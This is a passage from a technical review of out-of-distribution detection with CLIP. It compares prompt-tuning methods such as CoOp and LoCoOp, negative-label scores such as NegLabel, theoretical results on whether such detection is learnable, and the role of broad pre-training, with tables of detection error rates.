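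The mechanism can't be quite as simple as this example, because CoOp learns one context for all the classes. Miyai and colleagues used 16 context vectors, or 8,192 numbers, for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, which is about eight numbers per class and hardly enough to store a separate background for each. The context could still learn something more general, such as "an object in its usual surroundings", which would bring many class vectors closer to pictures of surroundings. Miyai and colleagues do not measure this movement directly. Their evidence is that detection improves when training pushes the background away.

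### LoCoOp step by step

The image encoder of CLIP-B/16 cuts a picture into a grid of 14 × 14 patches and normally pools them into one image vector. LoCoOp (Local regularized Context Optimization) also uses the patches separately. For each training image of class $y$, it works as follows:

1. **Compute patch features.** Take each patch's values from the encoder's last attention layer and project them into the space that images share with text. CLIP already contains the necessary projections, so this step needs no training. It gives one vector $f_i$ per patch.
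2. **Classify every patch.** Compare $f_i$ with the class vectors and apply the softmax, as for a whole image. This gives a probability $p_i(m)$ for each name $m$.

3. **Mark the background.** A patch counts as background if the true class is not among its top $K$ predictions:

$$J = \{\,i : \operatorname{rank}(p_i(y)) > K\,\}$$

4. **Maximise entropy on the marked patches.** Entropy, $H(p_j) = -\sum_m p_j(m)\log p_j(m)$, measures how evenly the probability is spread over the names. The extra loss for a patch $j$ in $J$ is $L_{\text{ood}} = -H(p_j)$.
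5. **Add this to the classification loss:**

$$L = L_{\text{CoOp}} + \lambda L_{\text{ood}}$$

Miyai and colleagues set $K$ = 200 and $\lambda$ = 0.25. A patch of lawn in a beagle photograph therefore counts as background if at least 200 other names fit it better than "beagle" does. The entropy of the patch's name probabilities is 0 when one name has all the probability and about 6.9, the maximum, when each of the 1,000 names has 0.1%.

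The extra loss pushes background patches to match all the known class names equally well, whether the similarities are high or low. This differs slightly from the aim Miyai and colleagues describe, which is to make the background dissimilar to every known name. Like CoOp's own loss, the extra loss acts on the gap between the best match and the rest, so it should help MCM more reliably than MS.

The exact value of $K$ matters little, except at the extremes. At $K$ = 0, every patch counts as background, including those showing the beagle, and detection gets worse. At $K$ = 1,000, no patch counts as background, so the method is just CoOp. Even at $K$ = 980, with about one background patch per image, LoCoOp did much better than CoOp. The extra loss makes training take about 1.4 times as long, but training CoOp for 70 passes through the data instead of 50 made no difference.

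### One image and sixteen

Miyai and colleagues tested both methods on ImageNet-1k with the four unseen collections from the previous section. They scored images with MCM and with GL-MCM, which adds to MCM the highest probability of any known name in any single patch. The table shows the average FPR95 in percent.

| Images per class | CoOp, MCM | LoCoOp, MCM | CoOp, GL-MCM | LoCoOp, GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
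| None (zero-shot) | 42.82 | 42.82 | 35.47 | 35.47 |
| 1 | 44.81 | 40.17 | 36.58 | 33.52 |
| 2 | 41.85 | 38.89 | 36.91 | 32.30 |
| 4 | 40.39 | 36.95 | 33.82 | 29.61 |
| 8 | 38.52 | 36.00 | 31.80 | 28.20 |
| 16 | 36.83 | 33.98 | 30.67 | 28.66 |

As in the later replications, plain CoOp with MCM had an error 2 points higher than zero-shot CLIP's when trained on one image per class, and 6 points lower when trained on 16. The experiment therefore supports Miyai and colleagues' warning when images are scarce and Ming and Li's optimism when there are enough of them. LoCoOp beat zero-shot CLIP at every training-set size, and its error with MCM was 2.5 to 4.6 points lower than CoOp's.

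Backgrounds probably do not explain all the damage from training on a single image. CoOp's accuracy on the known classes also fell, from 67.01% to 66.23%, which looks like ordinary overfitting. Most of the harm to detection was on iNaturalist, where the error rose from 30.94% to 43.38%, while the error on Textures fell by 7 points. LoCoOp recovered less than half of the loss on iNaturalist. Its lead over CoOp with one image was largest on SUN and Places, at 5.3 and 7.5 points. Those two collections consist of scenes like those behind the objects in ordinary photographs, so these larger leads fit the background explanation well.

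With 16 images, accuracy was slightly lower with the protection (71.7%) than with CoOp (72.1%). Miyai and colleagues suggest that green grass helps a model recognise a dog, so a model that ignores it loses a useful clue.

The choice of score matters here as well. Zero-shot CLIP scored with GL-MCM had a lower error than LoCoOp scored with MCM and trained on up to eight images per class. The results also depend on the encoder. In *GP-Adapter*, Saito, Ogata and Hiroi (2026) reran both methods with 16 images and got similar results on CLIP-B/16 (37.21% for CoOp and 33.38% for LoCoOp). On the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, however, LoCoOp's error was 49.79%, no better than zero-shot CLIP (49.66%) and clearly worse than CoOp (44.40%). Miyai and colleagues had found a lower error for LoCoOp (34.45%) than for CoOp (38.27%) on ResNet-50, but they used GL-MCM.

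### Crops and local prompts

Background patches and random crops can both serve as outliers in place of real images of unseen classes. ID-like prompt learning, which Bai, Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses CLIP to find outliers among random crops that lie close to the known classes, and trains prompts to distinguish these outliers from the known classes.

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Local-Prompt*, crop each training image at random several times and compare the crops with "a photo of a beagle". The crops that match best serve as further examples of beagles, and the crops that match worst serve as outliers. The method then trains prompts that it compares only with patches: one for each known class and a few negative prompts that belong to no class. For an outlier crop, the loss is

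$$L_{\text{neg}} = -\log\frac{N}{P+N}$$

where $P$ and $N$ add up the exponentiated patch similarities to the class prompts and to the negative prompts, counting only the best-matching patches for each prompt. The loss falls as the negative prompts claim more of the crop. A further term keeps the negative prompts different from one another. The prompt for the whole image stays fixed during training, so a user can later replace it with one from CoOp or LoCoOp.

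*A Novel Fine-Tuned CLIP-OOD Detection Method with Double Loss Constraint* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects results for these methods from earlier papers. All use CLIP-B/16 with 16 images per class, and the figures are FPR95 in percent.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 28.25 | 31.15 | 39.12 | 41.86 | 35.09 |
| LoCoOp | 17.58 | 22.82 | 32.21 | 45.27 | 29.47 |
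| ID-like | 9.71 | 38.93 | 47.06 | 32.82 | 32.12 |
| Local-Prompt with LoCoOp | 8.63 | 23.23 | 31.74 | 34.50 | 24.52 |

LoCoOp does better than CoOp on scenes and slightly worse on textures. ID-like is very good on iNaturalist and good on textures, but worse than unprotected CoOp on both collections of scenes. A stand-in outlier is a guess about what unseen images will look like, and each method does well where its guess is right. Combining two guesses gave the best average. Extra training against imagined outliers can also make results worse. NegPrompt and LSN, two methods in the same compilation that learn negative prompts, have averages of 37.34% and 39.59%, both worse than CoOp's.

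Liu and colleagues raise a more basic objection to methods that rely on patches. The encoder mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch showing lawn contains traces of the beagle next to it. Liu and colleagues also consider single patches too noisy to be reliable evidence.

### Ten thousand wrong names

Protection need not involve training. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, leave CLIP as it is and give the known names more competition. Their method, NegLabel, takes nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large lexical database of English, and keeps the 10,000 that lie furthest from the known names in CLIP's text space. If $s_k$ is the image's similarity to known name $k$ and $n_j$ its similarity to negative word $j$, the score is

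$$S_{\text{NegLabel}} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{n_j/\tau}}$$

with $\tau$ = 0.01. This is the share of the probability that goes to the known names together. A beagle that CLIP splits 55 to 45 between two similar breeds has a low MSP, but it loses nothing here, because both breeds are on the list. To limit the effect of a chance match with one negative word, the method divides the words into 100 groups, computes the score for each group and averages the results.

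On ImageNet-1k, NegLabel's average FPR95 was 25.40%, compared with 43.93% for zero-shot CLIP with MCM. NegLabel used no training images, yet it beat LoCoOp trained on 16 images per class. Even using 10,000 randomly chosen words lowered FPR95 to 34.69%.

Jiang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model. Each negative word matches a known image with probability $p_1$ and an unseen image with a slightly higher probability $p_2$, independently of the other words. The detector counts matches and flags images with too many. With invented values of $p_1$ = 1% and $p_2$ = 1.2%, 1,000 words give a known image 10 matches on average and an unseen image 12. Random variation hides this difference, so FPR95 is about 82%. With 10,000 words, the averages are 100 and 120, and FPR95 falls to 37%. With 50,000 words, it would be under 1%.

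In the experiments, however, the error fell from 36.14% with 1,000 words to 25.40% with 10,000, then rose to 31.67% with 50,000. In the model, every word is equally informative, but the method takes the words most distant from the known names first, so later additions lie closer to those names and begin to match known images too.

### ΔEnergy, GP-Adapter and the best results so far

Zhu and colleagues tested how well models distinguish known classes from unseen ones when the known classes also change in appearance. They treated 40% of the ImageNet classes as known and the other 60% as unseen, and took the known-class test images from variants of ImageNet that include sketches and other unfamiliar styles.

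| Method | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP, MCM | 70.30 |
| Zero-shot CLIP, ΔEnergy | 67.16 |
| CoOp, MCM | 73.15 |
| LoCoOp, GL-MCM | 74.33 |
| NegPrompt, GL-MCM | 86.66 |
| Tuned with Zhu and colleagues' loss, ΔEnergy | 65.90 |

LoCoOp and NegPrompt, both designed to detect unseen classes, did worse than CoOp and worse than no fine-tuning. The patch-based score may be partly responsible, since CoOp did not use it. But LoCoOp also had a higher error than zero-shot CLIP (35.2%, against 27.2%) in a second test, which used known classes from two datasets that mix image sources and styles. This seriously weakens the case for protection. Training a model to be less confident about unfamiliar parts of an image may also make it less confident about a known class, such as beagles, shown in an unfamiliar style.

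Zhu and colleagues' score starts from the energy, $E = -\log\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}$. It sets the highest similarity to zero and measures how much the energy rises, does the same with the second highest, and averages the two changes. An image with one clear match changes a great deal. At the temperature they used, 0.01, the formula reduces almost exactly to

$$\Delta\text{Energy} \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log(1-p_1) + \log(1-p_2)\right]$$

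where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are here the two highest ordinary softmax probabilities. With only the first term, the score would rank images exactly as MSP does. The second term gives some credit to an image that CLIP divides between two similar classes. The 55-to-45 beagle scores 0.70, still below the 0.95 of the sparrow from the earlier table, but much closer than with the first term alone (0.80 against 1.78).

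Zhu and colleagues also prove that ΔEnergy accepts no more images from unseen classes than MCM if the highest similarity is at most $\tau \ln 2$. At $\tau$ = 0.01 this limit is 0.007, but CLIP's similarities for matching pairs are typically around 0.3. The guarantee therefore does not cover their experiments, and the evidence for ΔEnergy is experimental.

Most of the improvement over MCM came from the score. The training loss, which hides part of each image vector and penalises the model if the rest matches the known names less well, lowered the error by a further 1.3 points. That is less than the 1.7-point variation reported for the tuned model.

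GP-Adapter adds protection at the scoring stage, using the labelled images but no gradient training. For each class, Saito and colleagues fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a variance, to the stored image vectors. They fit another to the text and combine the two. The variance is small near the stored images and grows with distance from them. A new photograph of a beagle lies near the images of one class and far from those of the others, so its variances differ widely between classes. A fox lies far from all of them, so its variances are similar. The score multiplies the highest class probability by a factor between 1 and 2 that grows with this difference:

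$$S = p_{\max}\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2_{\max} - \sigma^2_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\max} + \sigma^2_{\min}}\right)$$

With 16 images per class on ImageNet-1k, GP-Adapter alone had an average FPR95 of 36.04%. Combining it with CoOp gave 31.39%, and combining it with LoCoOp gave 30.23%. Adding GP-Adapter to both methods narrowed LoCoOp's lead over CoOp from 3.8 points to 1.2, which means a better score can also provide much of the benefit of LoCoOp's training. With four or fewer images per class, GP-Adapter was only about as good as zero-shot MCM.

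The result also depends on one setting, a cap on how closely each Gaussian process may fit its few images. With the cap at 0 or −5, the combination with LoCoOp had an error of about 30%. With no cap, or a cap of −10, the error was about 33%, the same as LoCoOp alone.

The lowest error in any of these papers is Lu, Guo and colleagues' 14.09%. Their method, DOT-OOD, trains the deeper layers of both encoders on 16 images per class, so it is not light fine-tuning. It also uses CSP, a successor of NegLabel that builds its negative labels from modified names of broad categories. Lu, Guo and colleagues tried four scores before and after training:

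| Score | FPR95 before training (%) | FPR95 after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 42.61 | 32.93 |
| GL-MCM | 35.06 | 32.17 |
| NegLabel | 25.40 | 16.06 |
| CSP | 17.51 | 14.09 |

Replacing MCM with CSP cut the error by 25 points without any training, and training cut it by another 3.4. In a direct test of whether ordinary fine-tuning needs protection, training with the cross-entropy loss alone raised the error with CSP slightly, from 17.51% to 18.55%, even with 16 images. Adding two losses, which pull images towards their class names and push images of different classes apart, brought it down to 14.09%. This improvement depended on first adjusting the image vectors towards the text; without that adjustment, the error was 23.66%, worse than with cross-entropy alone.

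### Are negative labels OOD labels?

The best results above depend on negative labels, so it matters whether these labels break the rule against using information about the unseen classes. Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the names of the unseen classes. NegLabel's method differs from theirs only in averaging over groups and in where the additional names come from.

That difference is the main argument in NegLabel's favour. Jiang and colleagues choose the words from the known names and a dictionary, and they would choose the same words whatever the test contained. *CLIPScope* (2024), which describes a related method, treats any overlap with the test classes as a sign that the selection works well. It adds an analogy: researchers accept CLIP in zero-shot tests although its pre-training may have covered the material. A user in the real world can also download a dictionary without knowing what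 will turn up. (*CLIPScope* further suggests that developers add the names of classes they expect. Those would be OOD labels.)

The opposing argument is that the test results may not show whether a detector can infer that a class is new. If the dictionary contains the name of a plant in iNaturalist, the detector can recognise the plant without working out that it fits none of the known names. NegLabel's error on iNaturalist was 1.91%, which Jiang and colleagues themselves found surprising. Its error on Places was 35.59%. Li and colleagues similarly worry that methods that add texts with "no" or "not" may identify unseen classes outright instead of inferring that they are new.

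However, simply negating the known class names seems to help little. When Fort and colleagues paired each CIFAR-100 name with "the opposite of" that name, AUROC was 61.37%, below the 69.49% they got from the known names alone. This suggests that negative labels help because they name other things.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) is a benchmark of unseen classes found among ImageNet's own validation images. It gives an idea of how far dictionary words are from the true names when the unseen classes resemble the known ones. Averaged over several models, NegLabel's score had an FPR95 of 74.6% with WordNet words and 58.6% with close relatives of the known classes that a language model suggested. The benchmark also supplies the 522 true names, but only as an "oracle" that marks the best achievable result, not for use in a legitimate detector.

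Under the definition used here, dictionary words are not OOD labels, because they give no information about which unseen classes will appear. Nor are a language model's suggestions, if the model is given only the known class names. But the good results on iNaturalist may not extend to things with no dictionary entry, such as a new product or an unnamed manufacturing defect. Repeating the test with the test classes' names and synonyms removed from the dictionary would show how much of the gain depends on those words.

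### Sensitivity to wording

Detectors that rely on text are also sensitive to how the prompts are worded. In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP without fine-tuning, using the names of the known classes and a few general prompts such as "an unrelated object". When they added noise or blur to the images, AUROC mostly stayed stable, although strong salt-and-pepper noise lowered it noticeably. When they reworded the prompts for the known classes with synonyms and paraphrases, AUROC tended to fall, and to fall more when the new wording was further from the original in CLIP's text space. The correlation was about −0.42, so distance explains less than a fifth of the variation.

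Lee and colleagues also warn of typos and deliberate tampering, but their supporting experiments vary the length and vocabulary of the general prompts, which is weaker evidence. Their finding about paraphrases is more relevant to fine-tuning. To the text encoder, a prompt learned by CoOp is another rewording of "a photo of a", and CoOp trains the prompt only to classify the known classes correctly.

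Negative labels must be neither too broad nor too narrow. Lee and colleagues found that detection became much worse when they added "a photo of a pet" as a negative prompt to a pet-breed classifier. *NegRefine* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which WordNet supplies "blue-eyed African daisy" as a negative label although "daisy" is a known class. CLIP tends to score the more specific name higher, so the detector can wrongly reject an image of a daisy.

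NegLabel's selection rule helps explain how such words get in. It ignores the nearest 5% of the known names when measuring a word's distance from them, to protect against oddities in the list. With 1,000 known classes, a word can lie very close to as many as 50 of them and still count as distant. With a short list of cat and dog breeds, the rule would instead tend to leave out "fox", which probably lies close to most of the dog names, even though it is the negative label that would be most useful to the pet classifier.

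## The case that known classes alone cannot teach a model what is unseen

Background patches, random crops and dictionary words are guesses about what unseen images will look like. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such adjustments will not make detection reliable. A classifier learns the features that tell its own classes apart, which may not be the features that set those classes apart from everything else.

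Li and colleagues illustrate this with two small experiments. In the first, they trained LeNet-5, a very small network, on cars and trucks and then showed it dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as for real trucks. In the second, they trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could detect dogs. This distance measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class centre, relative to the spread of the known images in each direction. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The features of dogs lay almost on top of those of cats, presumably because fur was enough to identify a cat in this task.

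### Doubt, distance and being unseen

MSP measures how sure the model is about which known class fits, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an image's features are. Neither measures whether the image belongs to any known class. Li and colleagues looked for images on which these scores are misleading about that.

Some images of known classes are ambiguous. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a mug, all of which are ImageNet classes, so a good model should be unsure which label to give. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of only about 0.6 when comparing such images with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet-1k. Models also give confident labels to some images of unseen classes. On the "striped" images in Textures, all the confidence-based scores performed at about chance level. MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5% across 14 models and three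 unseen collections. For CLIP-L/14, its FPR95 was 68.6% on ImageNet-OOD and 54.3% on Textures.

Ambiguous images are less of a problem for MCM than for MSP, because an image that fits two names well can still match both far better than the average name. Li and colleagues tested three other confidence-based scores but not MCM. Confident mistakes are harder to avoid. If a dog image's similarities to the known names look like a truck image's, no score computed from those similarities can tell the two apart.

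Modelling the known images directly, without a classifier, does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues give an example in which each image is a single number. Known images follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and unseen ones follow the same distribution centred on 2. A perfect model of the known images scores each image by its closeness to 0, which gives an AUROC of 86%. A wrong model, centred far below 0, in effect gives smaller numbers higher scores and reaches 92%. If the unseen images were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 8%. The best score therefore depends on where the unseen images lie, which a model cannot learn from known images, however many it has.

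### Missing features and unknown directions

Distance scores can fail because the features may not contain the difference between known and unseen images, or because they may contain it in a direction that the detector does not single out. To test which, Li and colleagues used four networks trained on ImageNet-1k and fitted a linear classifier to features of both known and unseen images. They call it an oracle because a real detector has no unseen images to learn from. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not fully separate held-out known images from held-out unseen ones.

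Calling the remaining error irreducible is slightly too strong. The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can draw only a flat boundary. If the known images formed a ring around the unseen ones, it would do badly, while a detector that measured the distance to the nearest known image could do well. The oracle gives a reasonable estimate of what the features contain, but not a strict limit.

For the second problem, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They applied it to known and unseen features together and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This improved the Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

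But the useful directions differed between collections. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but significantly worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, two existing methods that try to discount irrelevant directions using only known images, gave the transformers little or no improvement. In these experiments, choosing the directions well required examples from the unseen collection, which are OOD labels.

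Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 settings across seven datasets. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the unseen class reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to known data matched it. The gap was often moderate, but it was large when the unseen class was a newsgroup about Mac hardware, where the classifier reached 0.88 and the detectors 0.51 to 0.60.

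The same study gives a reason to check the training data before attributing a failure to the detector. One detector of unfamiliar documents had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The supposedly unseen class, memos, had been part of the training data. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, AUROC rose to 0.911.

### Outliers, extra classes and larger models

Li and colleagues also tested several common remedies, including outlier exposure, which adds outlier images to training and rewards the model for spreading its probability evenly over the known names when it sees them. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 became better at detecting most unseen collections, though not handwritten digits. Its accuracy on known classes with a changed appearance fell by more than 10%. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that LoCoOp, which uses background patches in much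 the same way as outlier images, did worse than no fine-tuning when the known classes also changed in style.

Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else", but when Li and colleagues tested this, the extra class worked only for things that resembled its examples. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

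More images of known classes may not help a model detect unseen ones. Bayesian methods measure how uncertain a model is about its parameters, and this uncertainty shrinks towards zero as training data grows, even though the model is just as likely to meet an unseen class. In a test with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks as known classes, detection got worse as the training set grew. But CoOp with MCM improved with more images, so this does not hold for every score.

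Performance improved slowly with model size. Li and colleagues compared 12 models, including two versions of CLIP and one CLIP model fully fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. The largest was a version of DINOv2, an image encoder trained on 142 million images without captions. Even with DINOv2's features, the oracle had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical score was clearly worse than the oracle.

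Some of the best models in a separate comparison of 54 are an important exception. They had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD is drawn, and they detected ImageNet-OOD much better than other models with nearly the same accuracy on known classes. Li and colleagues accept that pre-training on data similar to the unseen classes "softens" the problem. CLIP's pre-training may do the same for many everyday classes.

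### What it means for detection to be learnable

All these results concern particular models and scores. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask whether any algorithm could succeed. They imagine a set of possible worlds, each with its own distribution of known images and its own distribution of unseen ones. The algorithm receives $n$ labelled known images from one of these worlds and produces a classifier $h$, which can also answer "unseen". If every mistake counts equally, the risk of $h$ is its error rate:

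$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of test images that are unseen, $R^{\text{in}}$ is the error rate on known images, and $R^{\text{out}}$ is the share of unseen images that the classifier accepts. Detection is learnable if some algorithm $A$ gets arbitrarily close to the best available classifier as $n$ grows, at a rate that holds in every world:

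$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R(A(S)) - \inf_h R(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

$S$ is the training sample, and "inf" stands for the lowest risk that any classifier in the chosen family can reach or approach. Learnability is thus a property of a set of worlds and a family of classifiers together. Fang and colleagues prove that it requires the following condition for every $\alpha$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1:

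$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

The condition therefore requires a single classifier to achieve the lowest possible error on both known and unseen images. In a hypothetical example, huskies are the only known class and wolves are the unseen one. A tenth of the husky photographs look exactly like a fifth of the wolf photographs, and all the others are easy to tell apart. Accepting the ambiguous photographs as huskies lets in 20% of the wolves, while rejecting them loses 10% of the huskies. The right-hand side of the condition is zero, because one classifier can get every husky right and another can get every wolf right. The left-hand side is above zero whenever both animals occur, because no single classifier can do both. Accepting the ambiguous photographs is better if wolves make up less than a third of the images, and rejecting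 them is better otherwise, but a model cannot learn how common wolves will be from photographs of huskies.

Overlap of this kind makes detection unlearnable in general. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is also unlearnable over the set of all worlds without overlap if the family of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Ordinary neural networks usually have a finite VC dimension, which is normally enough for learning to succeed in standard supervised learning.

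Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened this result by removing the limit on the classifiers and allowing a weaker, non-uniform kind of learnability, in which the number of images needed may depend on the world and need not be known in advance. Even then, a lack of overlap between known and unseen classes does not guarantee learnability. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many worlds, including some in which the unseen class lies in the gaps between the training images. To detect the unseen class in all of them, a detector has to reject most new images of known classes too.

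They prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in all these worlds. If 10% of images are unseen, this bound is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error from accepting everything. The proof also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would suffice if some classifier in the family made no mistakes. In the counterexample, the correct rule accepts every point on a line segment except one, and a sample of known points does not reveal which one.

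### When detection is learnable

These negative results cover very large sets of worlds. Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection becomes learnable, at least in the non-uniform sense, in three cases with further assumptions, and they give a rule for each. All three cases also require that known and unseen images do not overlap.

| Assumption | Rule that works | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A gap wider than $\tau$ separates known and unseen images | Accept everything within $\tau$ of a training image | The value of $\tau$ |
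| The density of known images, or of unseen ones, changes gradually | Accept regions where known images are dense, or small neighbourhoods of the training images | A limit on how fast the density changes |
| Known images fill a convex region and do not pile up on its edge | Accept everything enclosed by the training images | That the region is convex |

In the first two cases, but not the third, we can also say in advance how many images are enough if we know a limit on how widely the known images spread.

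Fang and colleagues found further cases in which detection is learnable. In one, there are only finitely many possible distributions of known images, as for a team with one fixed dataset. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single classifier is nearly optimal both on the known images and on every unseen class that might appear. In another, the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, but there are $256^{150{,}528}$ of them at 224 × 224 pixels. If any image outside the training set might be unseen, the only safe rule is to accept only exact copies of the training images, which is useless in practice.

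The theory allows for working detectors, but each guarantee needs an assumption that the known images cannot confirm. The gap $\tau$, for example, depends on where the unseen images lie. The guarantees also describe what happens as the number of images grows, whereas few-shot tuning stops at 16 per class. With so few images, neighbourhoods small enough to exclude wolves may exclude most huskies too. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and they do not settle when unseen classes close to the known ones can be detected.

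### A class inside the accepted region

Once training is over and the threshold is set, the detector accepts a fixed region of possible images. If some or all of an unseen class lies inside this region, the detector accepts those images. The known images determined the region, and they would have been the same whichever unseen class appeared later. The region must also extend beyond the training images, because a useful detector has to accept new photographs of known classes.

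A CLIP classifier for 37 breeds has 37 class vectors, so every score computed from its similarities depends on at most 37 numbers. The image vector in CLIP-B/16 has 512. At least 475 directions therefore have no effect on MS, MSP and MCM, and a fox that differed from a dog only in those directions would get the same score as the dog. Negative labels help by adding class vectors that point in other directions. A detector that compares an image with stored training images avoids this problem because it uses all 512 numbers, but this also exposes it to the irrelevant directions that Li and colleagues describe.

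It is easy to make images that lie inside the accepted region but do not belong there. In *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023) altered 1,000 unseen images almost invisibly so that their CLIP vectors matched those of known images. For a very large CLIP model, AUROC fell from 87.6% to 50.3%.

Some natural classes also seem to lie there, though deliberate tampering does not show this. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports tests of a distance score on features from a small DINOv2 model that had no further training. With some types of colon tissue as known classes, the detector accepted 100% of the images of other types, while random scores would have accepted 95%.

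The argument shows that a detector can fail completely without any sign of it in the known images, but not how often real classes fall inside the region. The fox class, for example, might lie well outside it, and the detector would then work on foxes even though its training didn't guarantee that.

### The reply from broad pre-training

The network that confused dogs with cats had learned from three classes. CLIP had learned from captions about far more, including cats and dogs, so its training encouraged the image encoder to separate the two animals. Training a CoOp prompt on aeroplanes, cats and trucks leaves the encoder fixed, so the separation remains and the resulting model has learned from more than the known classes.

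There is good evidence that pre-training helps. Fort and colleagues' vision transformer, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, beat the previous best AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 by 11 points. Adaloglou and colleagues tested 25 encoders without tuning them or using class names, scoring each image by its similarity to the closest known training image. The very large CLIP model reached an AUROC of 98.2% with CIFAR-10 as known and CIFAR-100 as unseen. This test is close to the case in question because the known classes include dogs and cats, and the unseen classes include foxes and wolves. With the datasets swapped, AUROC was 87.6%. On NINCO, a collection checked by hand for overlap with ImageNet, it was 84.0%.

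These results show that Li and colleagues' first problem, missing features, is not inevitable. An encoder that learned about some classes earlier can separate them even when they are absent from the task, though not all equally well. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, detection with DINOv2 features wrongly accepted at most 7.2% of images from a different domain, such as photographs of another kind of subject. For unseen classes within the same domain, it accepted 63% of fashion images, 65% of satellite images and 89% of food images.

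How well a model detects unseen classes also depends on its encoder. On one test with closely related classes, *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an FPR95 of 17.23% for DINOv2 and 29.87% for CLIP. Without examples of an unseen class, a user cannot check whether the chosen encoder separates it from the known classes.

### What the reply leaves unproved after tuning

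The image vectors may contain information that separates known from unseen classes, even when the score does not reflect it. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a linear probe on fixed CLIP features. With CIFAR-10 as known and 30 ImageNet classes as unseen, MSP had an AUROC of 61.06%, although CLIP's pre-training data probably included those 30 classes. A network pre-trained on labelled ImageNet images reached 95.77%, but its labels had included the 30 "unseen" classes.

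Miyai and colleagues then compared images directly with the stored training images, using several encoders other than CLIP. With one encoder, AUROC rose from 49.23% to 100% when CIFAR-100 supplied the known classes. Part of that gain may come from image quality, because CIFAR images are enlarged from 32 × 32 pixels and look blurred next to ImageNet photographs. Caltech-101 does not have this problem, and the same encoder still improved from 85.36% to 96.36% with it, so the features contained information that the probe's confidence did not use.

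A linear probe drops the class names, so its failure does not carry over directly to CoOp, but CoOp has a related problem. Tuning moves the class vectors, which changes the directions that the scores measure and therefore the accepted region. A class that was outside the region before tuning can end up inside it, even though the encoder separates that class from the known classes as well as before. Nothing in CoOp's loss directly prevents this. The gains with MCM on ImageNet-1k show that tuning usually moved the region in a helpful direction for the collections tested, but they do not guarantee the same for another class.

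For full fine-tuning, the reply needs separate evidence that the model keeps the useful separations. Adaloglou and colleagues found that a linear probe on a large CLIP model beat full fine-tuning by an average of 7.3 AUROC points, with ImageNet as the known classes. However, they scored the probe with energy and the fine-tuned model with MSP, which was the weaker score in nearly all of their probe tests, so the comparison probably exaggerates the harm from fine-tuning. On NINCO, the smaller CLIP-B model, when fine-tuned, had a higher AUROC than the probe (80.94% against 79.23%).

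## Whether a detector can be set up from known images alone

The choice of score can also change whether light fine-tuning appears to improve detection. With MCM, all four of Ming and Li's adapted models had a lower FPR95 than zero-shot CLIP on each of the four smaller datasets. With MSP, the model's ordinary confidence, half of these improvements disappeared. The table gives the average FPR95 with MSP, in percent.

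| Known classes | Zero-shot CLIP | Tip-Adapter | Tip-Adapter-F | CoOp | CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 14.07 | 10.68 | 17.25 | 23.23 | 12.08 |
| Caltech-101 | 17.88 | 16.15 | 20.05 | 26.66 | 19.13 |
| Stanford-Cars | 14.60 | 4.93 | 14.92 | 17.85 | 15.97 |
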